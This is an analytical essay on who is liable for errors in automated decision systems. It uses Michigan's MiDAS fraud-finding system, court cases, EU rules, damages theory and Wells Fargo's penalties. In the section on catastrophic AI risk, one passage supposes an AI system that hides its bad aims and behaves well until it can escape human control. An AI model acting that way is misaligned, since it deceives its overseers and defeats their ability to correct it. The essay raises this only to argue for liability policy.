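| Choosing the rule | A careful operator would have seen the fault before using it | 100,000 |
| Failing to measure | A routine check would have exposed the fault by the end of March | 75,000 |
| Tolerating a known rate | The manager knew from the end of June and could have stopped it | 50,000 |
| Failing to repair | The operator could have found the people it underpaid, and didn't | 100,000 |

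Fault in choosing the rule is often hard to prove, because a rule can look sensible until it is applied to real claims. Not knowing about the errors is a weak excuse when one person can recheck 400 claims in ten weeks. Tolerating errors can be reasonable, as in the example of the $2 check. But the operator saves the cost of prevention while claimants bear the losses, so it can't decide whether to tolerate errors by looking only at its own budget.

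Failing to repair past errors is usually the clearest fault, because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted them. An operator that corrects the rule for new claims but leaves the old ones alone has knowingly left the loss with the claimants, even if it chose the rule carefully.

### How Michigan's computer found fraud

Michigan's unemployment system gives some evidence for each of these grounds. In 2010 the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion, and auditors found that it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments, according to *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024). The agency hired private companies to help build the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which began looking for fraud in October 2013.

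According to the dissent in the Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc*, some MiDAS cases began when a former employer objected to a claim. Others began when MiDAS compared a person's benefits with their quarterly wages, which it spread evenly over 13 weeks. If someone drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 at a new job in March, MiDAS assumed that they had earned $100 a week all quarter. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period.

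MiDAS then sent a questionnaire that didn't contain the word "fraud". One question was whether the person had intentionally given false information, and MiDAS ignored the answer if it was no. Another was why they thought they were entitled to benefits, with eight answers to choose from. MiDAS treated "I needed the money" as proof of fraud, and only people who chose "Other" got out of the automated process. It also treated anyone who didn't reply within ten days as guilty of fraud. The US Department of Labor found that most of the automated findings came from this last rule.

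Many people had little chance to reply. MiDAS looked back six years and used whatever address was on file, so the questionnaire often went to a former home. The penalty was four times the benefits, plus interest of 1% a month. In the dissent's example, $400 in benefits from four years earlier becomes a debt of $3,232. The letters gave a phone number for questions, but state auditors found that the agency had failed to answer over 90% of the calls.

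### What the 93% error rate measured

Michigan officials have often said that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time, and the agency's director repeated this in a letter to the state auditor (Dale (2023)). The figure comes from a review of 22,427 fraud findings that the computer had made without staff. Sources differ on who did the review. The Sixth Circuit's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019) credits the state auditor, while the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) describes a 2016 review of more than 20,000 such cases as part of the agency's own work. The 2023 dissent mentions that people have since questioned the figure.

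The 22,427 cases were not a random sample of MiDAS's findings. About 28,000 other findings had involved staff to some extent, and by May 2017 the agency had rechecked 14,454 of these and reversed 47.5%. If the same share of the rest were wrong, about two-thirds of all the findings were wrong. The total number of cases is also uncertain. The agency cited roughly 50,000, Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported 53,633, and the state's evidence in a later lawsuit gave 67,740.

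A reversal didn't mean that the person was innocent. In 72% of the reversals in cases with staff involvement, the original finding had relied on averaged wages. The agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which many didn't do. Some of these people may have cheated, but an agency needs evidence to accuse someone of fraud, so it makes sense to count a finding without evidence as an error.

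The 93% is the share of MiDAS's accusations that were wrong, and doesn't measure how often it accused innocent people. Suppose System A makes a fraud finding on 20,000 of its ten million claims, and 93% of those findings are wrong. The 18,600 false accusations are 0.2% of all claims, so a manager could truthfully report that 99.8% of claims did not lead to a false accusation. An operator that reports one error rate for the whole system can easily hide how often its most damaging decisions are wrong.

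### Suing the state

The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. Three months later it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and returned the money. Bauserman sued for additional damages, arguing that the state had taken his property without due process.

In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people can claim money from the state for violations of the state constitution if no other adequate remedy exists. Under the ruling, the state is also liable for what its agents do, whether or not they are following an official policy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a claim. The third would have applied an earlier test and refused damages under it. The majority's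 ruling means that victims of an automated system do not have to identify the particular official at fault.

The state agreed to pay $20 million, and a judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 3,200 people shared it, according to Bridge Michigan (2024), or an average of $6,250 each before legal fees. The agency had estimated that about 40,000 people were affected, but many of them had never paid anything. The agency owed a refund in only 13% of the staff-assisted cases it had reversed by May 2017. An earlier ruling had also limited claims to people who acted within six months of losing their money, a short time for anyone unaware of the automated accusation against them.

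### Many hands

Suing individuals was much harder. Dennis Thompson (1980) explained why in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. So many people contribute to a government decision that it is difficult to say who is responsible for it, a difficulty he called the *problem of many hands*. He would judge each official by what they contributed and what they knew or could have known, rather than blame whoever was in charge or everyone equally.

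Helen Nissenbaum (1996) applied the problem of many hands to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. She added three other obstacles to accountability: people regard bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while refusing liability for them. Regarding bugs as inevitable is close to the defense that every system errs, which may excuse a particular error but not an operator's never looking for errors.

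In 2017 Patti Jo Cahoo and others sued three contractors and 19 agency employees over MiDAS in federal court. The judge refused to allow a class action, partly because each person's case depended on whether the agency's notices had reached them. The Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* describes what the remaining officials did. The head of debt collection had no power to stop a collection, and her staff told people who disputed a debt to hang up and call customer service. The manager of the bankruptcy unit had no procedure for checking whether a fraud finding was valid. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy group, said he had advised against letting the computer find fraud this way, but he hadn't reviewed whether averaging wages was legal. Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director from April 2014, said she knew of no real problems beyond "a hiccup here or there".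 In August 2015 she had the automated fraud findings switched off after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often.

The judge dismissed the claims against three managers, including the collection and bankruptcy managers, because they had not approved the policies or forms. He let the claims against Geskey and Moffett-Massey continue. The Sixth Circuit then gave both *qualified immunity*, which protects officials unless they violated a clearly established right. The four remaining plaintiffs had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money, and no earlier case had clearly shown that such notices were inadequate. The majority agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy". The dissenting judge would have let a jury decide.

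Thompson's approach works fairly well for some of System A's errors. Whoever wrote the rule may be responsible for choosing it, and the manager who learned of the fault in June may be responsible for the 50,000 errors that followed, if she could have stopped them. But under this approach, nobody is at fault for failing to measure the error rate if measuring it was nobody's job. The operator can prevent this gap only by assigning the job in advance.

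### The vendors

CSG, one of the MiDAS contractors, advised the agency, managed the project and wrote the request for bids, which asked for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended averaging wages when an employer didn't respond and the claimant gave no credible figures. But it told the agency to make clear on the questionnaire that the matter concerned fraud, which the agency didn't do.

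In the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC* (2022), FAST, which built the system, argued that it had only followed the state's instructions. Judge David Lawson rejected this defense, noting that Michigan law already required agency representatives to examine claims. As in the Workday case, it wasn't enough for a vendor to say that its customer had the final word. Lawson confirmed that the plaintiffs could sue both companies for violating constitutional rights, which normally bind only the government. The companies' employees had worked alongside state staff, reported to a state manager and used state email addresses.

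The third vendor, SAS, left the case because its fraud detection software went live in June 2015, after the agency had made its findings against the plaintiffs (Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020)). The remaining four plaintiffs settled with CSG and FAST in January 2024 for $180,000, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *4 Michiganders falsely accused of unemployment fraud settle for $180K*. That is $45,000 per plaintiff before costs, far more than the average in Bauserman's case, but nobody else received anything from the settlement. Lawyers for both companies said they would have won at trial, and no court decided whether the vendors were liable.

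If System A's vendor recommended the faulty rule, it seems fair for the vendor to share the blame for that choice. But only the operator can see what happens to claimants and repay what it owes them. The operator should therefore remain responsible for measuring and correcting the errors unless the contract gives the vendor the data and the power to do so.

### What an organization knows and intends

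Some laws require proof that an organization knew what it was doing, which is hard to show when each employee knew only part of it. For example, one of A's analysts might know that the rule ignores certain dates, a complaints clerk that seasonal workers keep appealing, and a lawyer that those dates count in the workers' favor, without anyone knowing that A is unlawfully refusing seasonal workers.

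In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court held that a company's knowledge is the total of what its employees know, a doctrine called *collective knowledge*. A customer had withdrawn more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank hadn't reported the withdrawals as the law required. The court allowed the jury to add together what each employee knew because companies divide their work into small parts. Otherwise, a bank could avoid guilt by keeping its departments apart.

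Critics reply that combining innocent people's knowledge doesn't produce a guilty mind. In *The Mythology of Aggregate Corporate Knowledge* (1997), Hagemann and Grinstein argue that the Bank of New England case was really about a bank that had deliberately avoided learning the truth. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., refused to combine what different employees knew in a case about false claims for government money.

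The critics seem right where the law punishes deliberate wrongdoing. Claimants in negligence hardly need the doctrine, because they can argue that a careful operator would have brought the analyst, the clerk and the lawyer together. The difficulty is greatest for claims such as misfeasance in public office, which in the Robodebt litigation depended on what particular officials knew.

In *Culpable Corporate Minds* (2021), the Australian legal scholar Elise Bant argues that a company reveals its intentions through the systems it adopts and keeps using. Under this theory, which she calls *systems intentionality*, a court can determine the company's state of mind by asking what the system is set up to do, without having to find an employee who intended the result.

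One Australian case fits her theory well. Captain Cook College used recruiters to sign up students, who took on government loans to pay their fees. The college knew the risks but stopped phoning new students to check on them and ended a procedure that withdrew inactive students before they owed any money. In 2024 the High Court upheld a finding that this was unconscionable.

MiDAS could look similar. It treated a failure to respond as guilt, used old addresses and imposed large penalties, and the dissenting judge noted that the agency's operating fund grew by $152 million while it was in use. But the agency also had a real reason to look for fraud, and a system's predictable side effects aren't always its purpose. Hospitals, for example, know that some patients will catch infections but don't intend it. System A's 1% error rate is weak evidence of intent. The evidence would be much stronger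 if A rounded every payment down, or if the operator saw the errors, kept the rule and repaid only those who complained.

### Blaming the nearest person

When something goes wrong, people often blame whoever was closest to the machine. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls this person a *moral crumple zone*, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her article of that name describes accidents in which operators and pilots took the blame for systems they only partly controlled.

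System A's operator could shift blame for the system's errors onto staff by having ten clerks approve every decision. With 190,000 claims a week, the clerks would have less than eight seconds for each. A clerk who approves a wrong refusal has made a mistake, but the person who set the workload is more to blame.

The Michigan figures also suggest that staff can't do much about a faulty rule they have to follow. The agency reversed far fewer findings when staff had been involved, though those cases may have differed in other ways. But averaged wages, the largest known source of error, still accounted for about 34% of the staff-assisted findings it rechecked, and all the other reasons together for about 13%.

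### Procedures that work for most cases

American constitutional law already judges official procedures partly by how often they go wrong. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the government had to give George Eldridge a hearing before stopping his disability benefits. It weighed how much the person stands to lose, the risk of error and how far another safeguard would reduce it, and the cost to the government. The Court held, by six votes to two, that a review of written evidence was enough as long as a hearing was available later. It wrote that procedures should suit "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions".

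System A's average expected loss is $2 a claim, so the test would justify rechecking a sample of claims but not holding a $100 hearing before every decision. Rechecking 400 claims a month at $50 each costs $240,000 a year, or about 2.4 cents a claim. If the checks reveal the faulty rule after three months and the operator corrects it, claimants avoid $15 million in losses that year. The test also strongly favors having a person review fraud accusations. If a computer wrongly demands $2,000 in 93% of cases, a $50 review could prevent an average loss of up to $1,860.

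Who is at fault depends heavily on which error rate a court uses. Eldridge's side pointed out that 58.6% of the decisions appealed at one stage were reversed, while the government put the reversal rate for all decisions at 3.3%. People who appeal aren't a random sample, so neither number measures how many decisions were wrong. An average can also hide the few claimants who lose far more than $200.

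Jerry Mashaw argued in *The Management Side of Due Process* (1974) that hearings and appeals do too little to keep welfare decisions accurate. Appeals correct the cases of people who complain, but managers may learn little from them about the rest. He wanted agencies to find and correct errors through quality control, as a factory does, and suggested that due process could require it. Quality control suits automated systems even better than the clerks he had in mind, because one correction to a system can fix thousands of decisions.

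### An experiment with quality review

The best evidence on whether such checks work is discouraging. For nearly 15 years, the US Board of Veterans' Appeals, which decides disputes over veterans' benefits, had a team of lawyers review about 5% of its judges' draft decisions, chosen at random. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it.

Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019), in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, compared decisions randomly selected for review with unreviewed ones, among almost 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016. Random selection should have made the two groups alike in other respects. Review made no appreciable difference to how often veterans appealed or a court overturned the decision.

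The researchers concluded from internal records that this was probably by design. The Board used the same program to report how accurate its decisions were, so recording fewer errors made the Board look better even if its decisions did not improve.

The comparison would miss any benefit that reached all cases equally, such as judges writing more carefully because any draft might be checked. The program also corrected drafts one at a time, whereas a reviewer of System A would mainly look for a shared cause that an engineer could then remove for everyone. So the experiment doesn't show that random checks are useless, but it is a good reason not to let the people who benefit from a low error rate decide what counts as an error.

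### Who should do what

The operator should name one senior person who is responsible for the error rate and has the budget and authority to stop the system. In Michigan, the people closest to the collections had neither. The named person should be at fault for skipping the checks, hiding the results or ignoring them, but not whenever the rate is above zero, since that would create another crumple zone.

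People outside the owner's department should recheck a random sample of the system's decisions every month, without seeing the system's answers first. They should sample rare but serious decisions separately. If System A makes 20,000 fraud findings among ten million claims, a general sample of 400 claims will contain fewer than one of those findings on average. A separate sample of 400 fraud findings would contain about 372 false accusations if System A had MiDAS's error rate.

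The operator should also decide in advance which results will suspend automatic refusals. Suppose A normally gets 1% wrong, and the trigger is ten errors in a monthly sample of 400. Chance alone would set it off in fewer than one month in a hundred. If the true error rate rose to 3%, the trigger would go off in about three months out of four, and at 5% it would go off almost every month. It wouldn't catch a faulty rule that had caused a steady 1% from the beginning, so two errors with the same cause should also prompt a search for others. During a suspension, staff should take over the refusals and debt collection should stop, while payments continue.

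Finally, once the operator finds a shared cause, it should reopen every similar case without waiting for people to apply. It should do the same when it loses an appeal. Under this rule, the department would have had to review everyone's debts after the first tribunal ruling against Robodebt's averaging. Michigan switched off its automated fraud findings in August 2015 but left the one against Cahoo in place until 2017. She had filed for bankruptcy in September 2016, with a $34,475 debt to the agency on her credit report.

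Reopening old cases can be expensive if the logs are gone, and people need decisions to become final eventually. An operator could check a sample first, then reopen only the types of case where the fault appears. But a short deadline for claimants makes little sense when only the operator can see the pattern of errors.

### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act includes parts of this arrangement for high-risk systems. Vendors must state how accurate a system is, collect data on its performance throughout its use, and correct it if it breaks the rules. Operators must monitor it, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. Operators who have reason to think it endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must suspend its use and tell the vendor and the regulator. These duties don't start until December 2027 or later.

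The Act doesn't set a sample size or an error rate that requires suspension, and it doesn't make operators reopen old decisions. Six months of logs would also be of little use against a system like MiDAS, which looked back six years. The Act's introductory text leaves a larger gap by excluding systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. Robodebt's averaging and MiDAS's questionnaire rules might therefore fall outside the Act, although they caused the kind of correlated errors that monitoring could have caught.

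The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to help people sue. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company had broken certain duties, courts could also have presumed, under some conditions, that the breach caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Someone who loses money because an operator failed to monitor its system still has to rely mostly on national law to obtain evidence and prove causation.

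## How much to pay, and whether payment prevents the next error

Having to pay for errors gives an operator a reason to prevent them only if it expects to pay more than it would spend on prevention. For System A's small losses, the operator often expects to pay less, because most victims never claim. After a catastrophe, most victims would claim, but the operator may not have enough money to pay them.

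### The Hand formula for a whole system

In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, Judge Learned Hand proposed a test for negligence, now called the *Hand formula*. A company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the loss

By this test, a precaution on one of System A's claims or System B's trips is worth up to $2, the average loss on each. But correcting A's rule affects all ten million claims, so the cost of the correction should be compared with the whole year's loss of $20 million. If the correction costs $3 million a year and prevents every error, an operator that knows this and leaves the rule alone is careless.

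The operator may still save money by leaving the rule uncorrected. If only 5% of the victims claim their $200, it pays $1 million a year, which is $2 million less than correcting the rule would cost. It would correct the rule only if it expected more than 15% of them to claim. This assumes that the operator gains nothing from the errors, as when a late payment costs a claimant $200 in bank fees.

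### Multiplying the damages

One remedy is to make each successful claim more expensive. If victims recover for only a share *p* of the harm, multiplying their damages by *m* makes the operator pay for all of it when

p × m = 1, so m = 1 / p

With *p* at 5%, the multiplier is 20, so each of the 5,000 claimants gets $4,000 and the operator pays $20 million. Of each $4,000, $200 is compensation and $3,800 is *punitive damages*, which a court adds to punish or deter. Polinsky and Shavell argued in *Punitive Damages* (1998) that, for deterrence, courts should ordinarily award punitive damages if, and only if, the defendant had a significant chance of escaping liability. On that view, an operator that finds and compensates all of its victims should pay no punitive damages, however bad its rule was.

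Most people don't share this view of punishment. In *Do People Want Optimal Deterrence?*, Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade gave people injury cases that differed only in how likely the wrongdoer was to get caught, and people didn't award more when the chance was low. In a second study, substantial majorities rejected policies that raise penalties when detection is unlikely and lower them when it is likely. Their objection is reasonable when one wrongdoer in 20 gets caught and pays for the other 19. It is weaker for A's operator, which caused all 100,000 losses and would pay only for its own errors. Charging the operator that much is easier to justify than giving 5,000 people $4,000 each for a $200 loss while the other 95,000 get nothing.

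To set the multiplier, a court must also predict how it will change the number of people who claim, since many more will claim $4,000 than $200. If 20% claim, the operator pays $80 million for $20 million of harm. It might then approve doubtful claims to be safe, or stop offering the service.

Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, argues that the multiplier is "almost never necessary", because behaving better often makes a company less likely to be punished. Suppose an operator has a 60% chance of losing in court if its system causes $20 million of harm, and a 20% chance if it causes $10 million. With ordinary damages, the operator expects to pay $12 million in the first case and $2 million in the second. Halving its errors therefore saves it $10 million, the same as the harm it prevents, without any multiplier. This seems realistic when the operator's main risk is that a journalist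 or regulator notices an unusual number of errors. It is less realistic when the operator mainly escapes liability because people don't bother to claim $200, since each person would be no more likely to claim if twice as many were harmed.

American courts couldn't easily apply a multiplier of 20 anyway. In *Exxon Shipping v. Baker* (2008), the Supreme Court limited punitive damages in maritime cases to the amount of the compensation. Hersch and Viscusi, in *Punitive Damages by Numbers*, object that the Court took this limit from the median ratio in past verdicts, which is weak evidence of what is fair. Under the same limit, A's operator would pay $2 million in total, still less than the correction costs. In other cases the Court has said that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the compensation, but that a higher ratio may be right for injuries that are hard to detect. A ratio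 of nine would bring the total to $10 million, enough to make the correction worthwhile.

Public agencies may not have to pay punitive damages. In a case about an unlawful strip search, a federal appeals court held in 2000 that New York City was immune from them, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Ciraolo v. City of New York*. Judge Guido Calabresi, in *Ciraolo v. City of New York*, agreed that precedent required this result but thought a different one would better deter violations.

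### How many victims get paid

The 5% in the example is realistic. The best American figures are in the Federal Trade Commission's *Consumers and Class Actions* (2019), which uses data from seven settlement administrators on 149 settlements, mostly from 2013 to 2015. Where people had to file a claim, the median claim rate was 9%. The average weighted by the number of people notified was only 4%, because the rate was lower in the largest cases. At these rates, A's operator would pay $0.8 million to $1.8 million and would not change its rule.

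The amount on offer made little difference to how many people claimed. The weighted claim rate was 6% when the typical payment was under $10 and 7% when it was over $200. One likely reason is that many people never learned how much they could get. About a third of the notices gave no estimate of the payment, and in ten settlements with data, people opened only 14% of the emails. Claim rates averaged about 10% for mailed packets with a claim form, 6% for postcards and 3% for emails. The FTC warns that the type of notice may not explain these differences, since companies that send packets may also know their customers better.

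The effect of paperwork on claim rates is less clear. An earlier study by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that claim rates fell by nearly 90% when people had to supply documents, according to JD Supra. The FTC found no significant relationship between document requirements and claim rates.

Automatic payment reaches far more people than claim forms do. In settlements that sent checks without requiring a claim, recipients cashed 55% of them on average, and around 80% when the typical payment was at least $50, although only eight such settlements paid that much. If 80% of victims were paid, System A's operator would owe $16 million, so it would correct the rule. Public Citizen's *Federal Trade Commission issues staff report on class action notices* (2019) concluded that settlements should avoid claim forms wherever possible. But in Judicature's *Claims-Made Class Action Settlements*,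 a debate between lawyers, one side points out that forms are the only way to compensate people for small shop purchases that left no record. System A's operator doesn't need forms, because it knows whose claims it refused.

Fraud makes newer claim rates harder to interpret. One administrator counted 80 million fraudulent claims in 2023, an increase of 19,000% in two years, according to Jones Day's *Rising Fraudulent Claims Submitted to Class Action Settlement Funds Heighten Settlement Risk* (2024). The Ontario Bar Association's *Attack of the Bots* reports that a manufacturer that had sold about 875,000 child booster seats offered each buyer $50 and received over 3.3 million claims. *Digital Payments in Class Actions and Mass Torts* (2025), an annual report by the payment company Digital Disbursements, recorded the first decline in a common sign of fraud, with claims that shared a payment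 destination with another claim falling by 53%. But Drew Lewis's *Addressing the Challenges Created by Bulk Filers in Modern Class Action Administration* (January 2026) reports that law firms, websites and automated tools now routinely file claims in large batches, which can distort participation rates. A claim rate of 30% today might mean that more victims are getting paid or that more claims are fraudulent.

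Unclaimed settlement money may go to the people who did claim, to a charity (an arrangement called *cy pres*) or back to the operator. Giving it to charity does nothing for most victims, but it costs the operator as much as paying them would. If the money goes back to the operator, a $20 million settlement with a 5% claim rate costs it only $1 million plus fees. Judges reviewing a settlement should therefore look at what the operator will pay rather than the size of the fund.

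### Fixed or individual payments

Paying everyone the same sum will give money to some people who lost nothing. Assessing each person's loss will make the badly harmed wait, and may underpay those who can't prove what they lost. The Dutch compensation scheme appears to have had both problems.

Suppose System A's faulty rule refused 120,000 people. A correct rule would also have refused 20,000 of them, but the operator can't tell which without opening their files. The other 100,000 people lost $20 million in total. Of these, 99,000 lost $100 each and 1,000 lost $10,100 each. Assessing one person costs $300, and the office can assess 12,000 a year. Sending a standard payment costs $5.

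The table compares three schemes. The first assesses everyone, and the second sends everyone $200. The third sends everyone $100 and lets people apply for more. Of the 3,000 people who apply, 800 are among the 1,000 with large losses.

| | Assess everyone | $200 for everyone | $100 for everyone, more on application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payments | $20 million | $24 million | $20 million |
| Administration | $36 million | $0.6 million | $1.5 million |
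| Paid beyond what people lost | Nothing | $13.9 million | $2 million |
| Losses left unpaid | Nothing | $9.9 million | $2 million |
| Time needed for assessments | 10 years | None | 3 months |

Assessing everyone gets every payment right but costs $56 million to deliver $20 million, and for most people the assessment costs three times what they lost. The flat $200 is cheap, but it pays the 1,000 people with large losses only about 2% of what they are owed. The combined scheme does much better on both cost and accuracy, as long as the people with large losses apply. If only 50 of them did, $9.5 million would go unpaid. The operator should therefore use its records to look for people who probably lost a lot, such as those it refused many times, and invite them to apply.

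Who gets the money matters much less for deterrence. The operator pays roughly the full $20 million under all three schemes, so each gives it a good reason to correct the rule.

Some courts already divide damages in a similar way. In *O'Day, et al v. Nassau County, et al*, a class action over a New York county's unlawful policy of strip-searching people it had arrested, the judge found that every search injured the person's dignity. The court could therefore consider class-wide damages for that injury, separately from any further harm to particular people.

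### When a disaster costs more than the company has

Victims of a catastrophe will file claims without the incentive of multiplied damages, but the company may still not pay in full. Suppose an AI developer with $5 billion in assets has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster. The expected harm is $100 million a year. But the developer can't lose more than it has, so it expects to pay only $5 million a year, and wouldn't spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk. It faces 5% of the harm it causes, the same share as A's operator, but multiplying the damages by 20 would achieve nothing here because the developer couldn't pay the extra amount.

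Insurance could cover some of the gap, but insurers can't easily spread a risk that may hit many policyholders at once, which is one reason they have begun to exclude AI from coverage. After the worst disasters there may be no lawsuit, because the victims are dead or the courts have stopped working.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argues in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* that most of the expected harm from AI lies in disasters too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay earlier, by having courts award punitive damages after near misses, smaller accidents that could have been much worse. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* describes a system that reveals its bad aims before it can do catastrophic damage, so its developer will probably reprogram it or shut it down. A more cunning system might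 have behaved well until it could escape human control. Ordinary damages would cover only the harm that happened, even though the developer had also risked a catastrophe.

According to *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, punitive damages should make developers expect to pay about as much as the harm they expect to cause. In the example, the developer could not pay for $95 billion of the disaster's harm. The disaster has a one-in-a-thousand chance of happening each year, so the unpaid expected harm is $95 million a year. If a related near miss has a 2% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages for it should be $95 million divided by 0.02, or $4.75 billion, which the developer could just about pay.

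If near misses have only a 0.5% chance, the punitive damages rise to $19 billion, which the developer could not pay. Weil accepts that the scheme wouldn't work very well if developers expect near misses to be rare. Compulsory insurance with $20 billion of cover would let the developer pay up to $25 billion. That would leave $75 billion of the disaster uncovered and reduce the punitive damages to $15 billion, which the developer could pay. The policy would have to cover punitive damages, which some US states don't allow. By February 2026, Weil was proposing strict liability, insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for the risks that remain uninsurable, according to Harvard College (2026).

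The formula requires two probabilities that nobody can measure well, and both sides would have a large financial stake in the estimates. If the true chance of disaster were one in ten thousand, the $4.75 billion award would be about ten times too high. Developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without making a disaster any less likely. In the discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledged this problem and said the damages should depend heavily on how strongly the two risks are correlated. That is sensible, but the court would then have a third quantity to estimate. Most US courts also reserve punitive damages for outrageous conduct, so the law would have to change.

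Other critics, Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, see tort law mainly as a "gap-filler" until governments regulate advanced AI properly. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) replied that liability directly addresses the core problem that developers impose risks on other people. It also leaves the choice of precautions to developers, who usually know more about their systems than a regulator does. But liability depends on near misses happening, coming to light and leading to lawsuits, whereas a regulator can require precautions beforehand. For a risk that might materialize without warning, the critics seem right.

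### Fines and refunds at Wells Fargo

Regulators can also act after small errors, without waiting for anyone to sue. In December 2022 the CFPB ordered Wells Fargo to pay customers over $2 billion, plus a $1.7 billion penalty. The CFPB's *Consent Order* (2022) describes errors in car loans, mortgages and bank accounts that went back as far as 2011. Many of the errors, though not all, came from software. The bank agreed to the order without admitting most of the findings.

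One of them was very close to System A's. When homeowners asked for easier repayment terms, a faulty formula overstated the legal fees, so the bank turned down some who qualified. The bank noticed the fault in late 2013, decided it wasn't affecting anyone's application, and tried to correct it. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction hadn't worked. About 3,200 mortgage accounts had the wrong outcome, some ending in foreclosure, and the bank is paying $77.2 million, or about $24,000 per account. Other errors were much smaller per customer. The bank wrongly charged monthly fees to more than four million account holders, and is paying them about $35 each.

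The order combined fixed payments with payments based on each customer's losses. An automated fraud filter had flagged accounts for staff to review, and the bank had frozen more than a million customers' accounts for an average of at least two weeks. The CFPB required the bank to pay each affected customer at least $150, regardless of the harm the freeze had caused. The bank also had to pay people whose cars it had wrongly repossessed $4,000 for transportation and other expenses, plus repossession costs, any shortfall in the car's sale price and several other losses. It couldn't make customers give up their right to sue in exchange for the money.

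Refunds alone wouldn't have given the bank much reason to be careful, because it would only have been returning money it shouldn't have had. The same is true of System A if the operator keeps the $200 whenever the system wrongly refuses a claim. Suppose the operator keeps $20 million this way, saves $3 million by not correcting the rule, and later refunds 80% of the victims. It is still $7 million better off than if it had corrected the rule, so correcting it would be more profitable only if the operator expected a penalty of more than $7 million on top of the refunds.

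Wells Fargo's penalty was of this kind. The bank couldn't insure against it, deduct it from its taxes or use it to reduce what it owed customers who sued. The penalty and refunds together came to roughly $1.85 for every dollar refunded. Under the multiplier, that is enough to deter a bank that expects at least a 54% chance of having to pay. Some of these errors lasted a decade, so Wells Fargo may well have thought its chance of having to pay was lower than that.

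The evidence on whether the penalties worked is mixed. *Wells Fargo Bank, N.A* records that the CFPB had already fined the bank $1 billion in April 2018 over car insurance and mortgage fees. Yet the wrongful monthly fees continued until November 2020, and some of the car loan errors until 2022. When the CFPB announced its 2022 order, it called the bank a "repeat offender". But according to the order, the bank had sped up its corrections since 2020, and nobody knows how fast it would have moved without the first fine. Fortune (2022) reported that the bank's shares rose 0.7% on the morning of the order, but investors may have expected a worse penalty, so the rise doesn't show that this one was too small. Wells Fargo (2025) announced in January 2025 that the order had ended, though it could have lasted until that December.

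### Which instrument suits which harm

The best remedy for many small losses is to order the operator to repay everyone automatically, with a standard sum for most people and an individual assessment for those who lost a lot. The operator should also pay a penalty larger than what it saved or kept. Multiplying the damages adds little when the refunds reach nearly everyone.

If the operator's records are too poor to identify the victims, a regulator can estimate the total harm from a sample and charge the operator for all of it. People who come forward get what they lost, and the rest goes to a public fund or a charity, not back to the operator. This deters as well as a multiplier of 20 would, without paying anyone $4,000 for a $200 loss. It also removes the advantage of keeping poor records.

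Ordinary damages and liability insurance suit accidents like System B's crash, where the victims know who harmed them and the operator can pay. Multiplying the damages in these cases would make the operator spend too much on prevention. For a disaster that no company or insurer could pay for, the main tool has to be safety rules that apply before anything goes wrong. Compulsory insurance and damages for near misses can support those rules but are too uncertain to replace them.

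Payment is least effective at preventing errors by public agencies, such as those behind Robodebt and the Dutch scandal, because the money comes from taxpayers. Ordering these agencies to stop using the rule and reopen the old cases is likely to prevent more errors than making them pay more.
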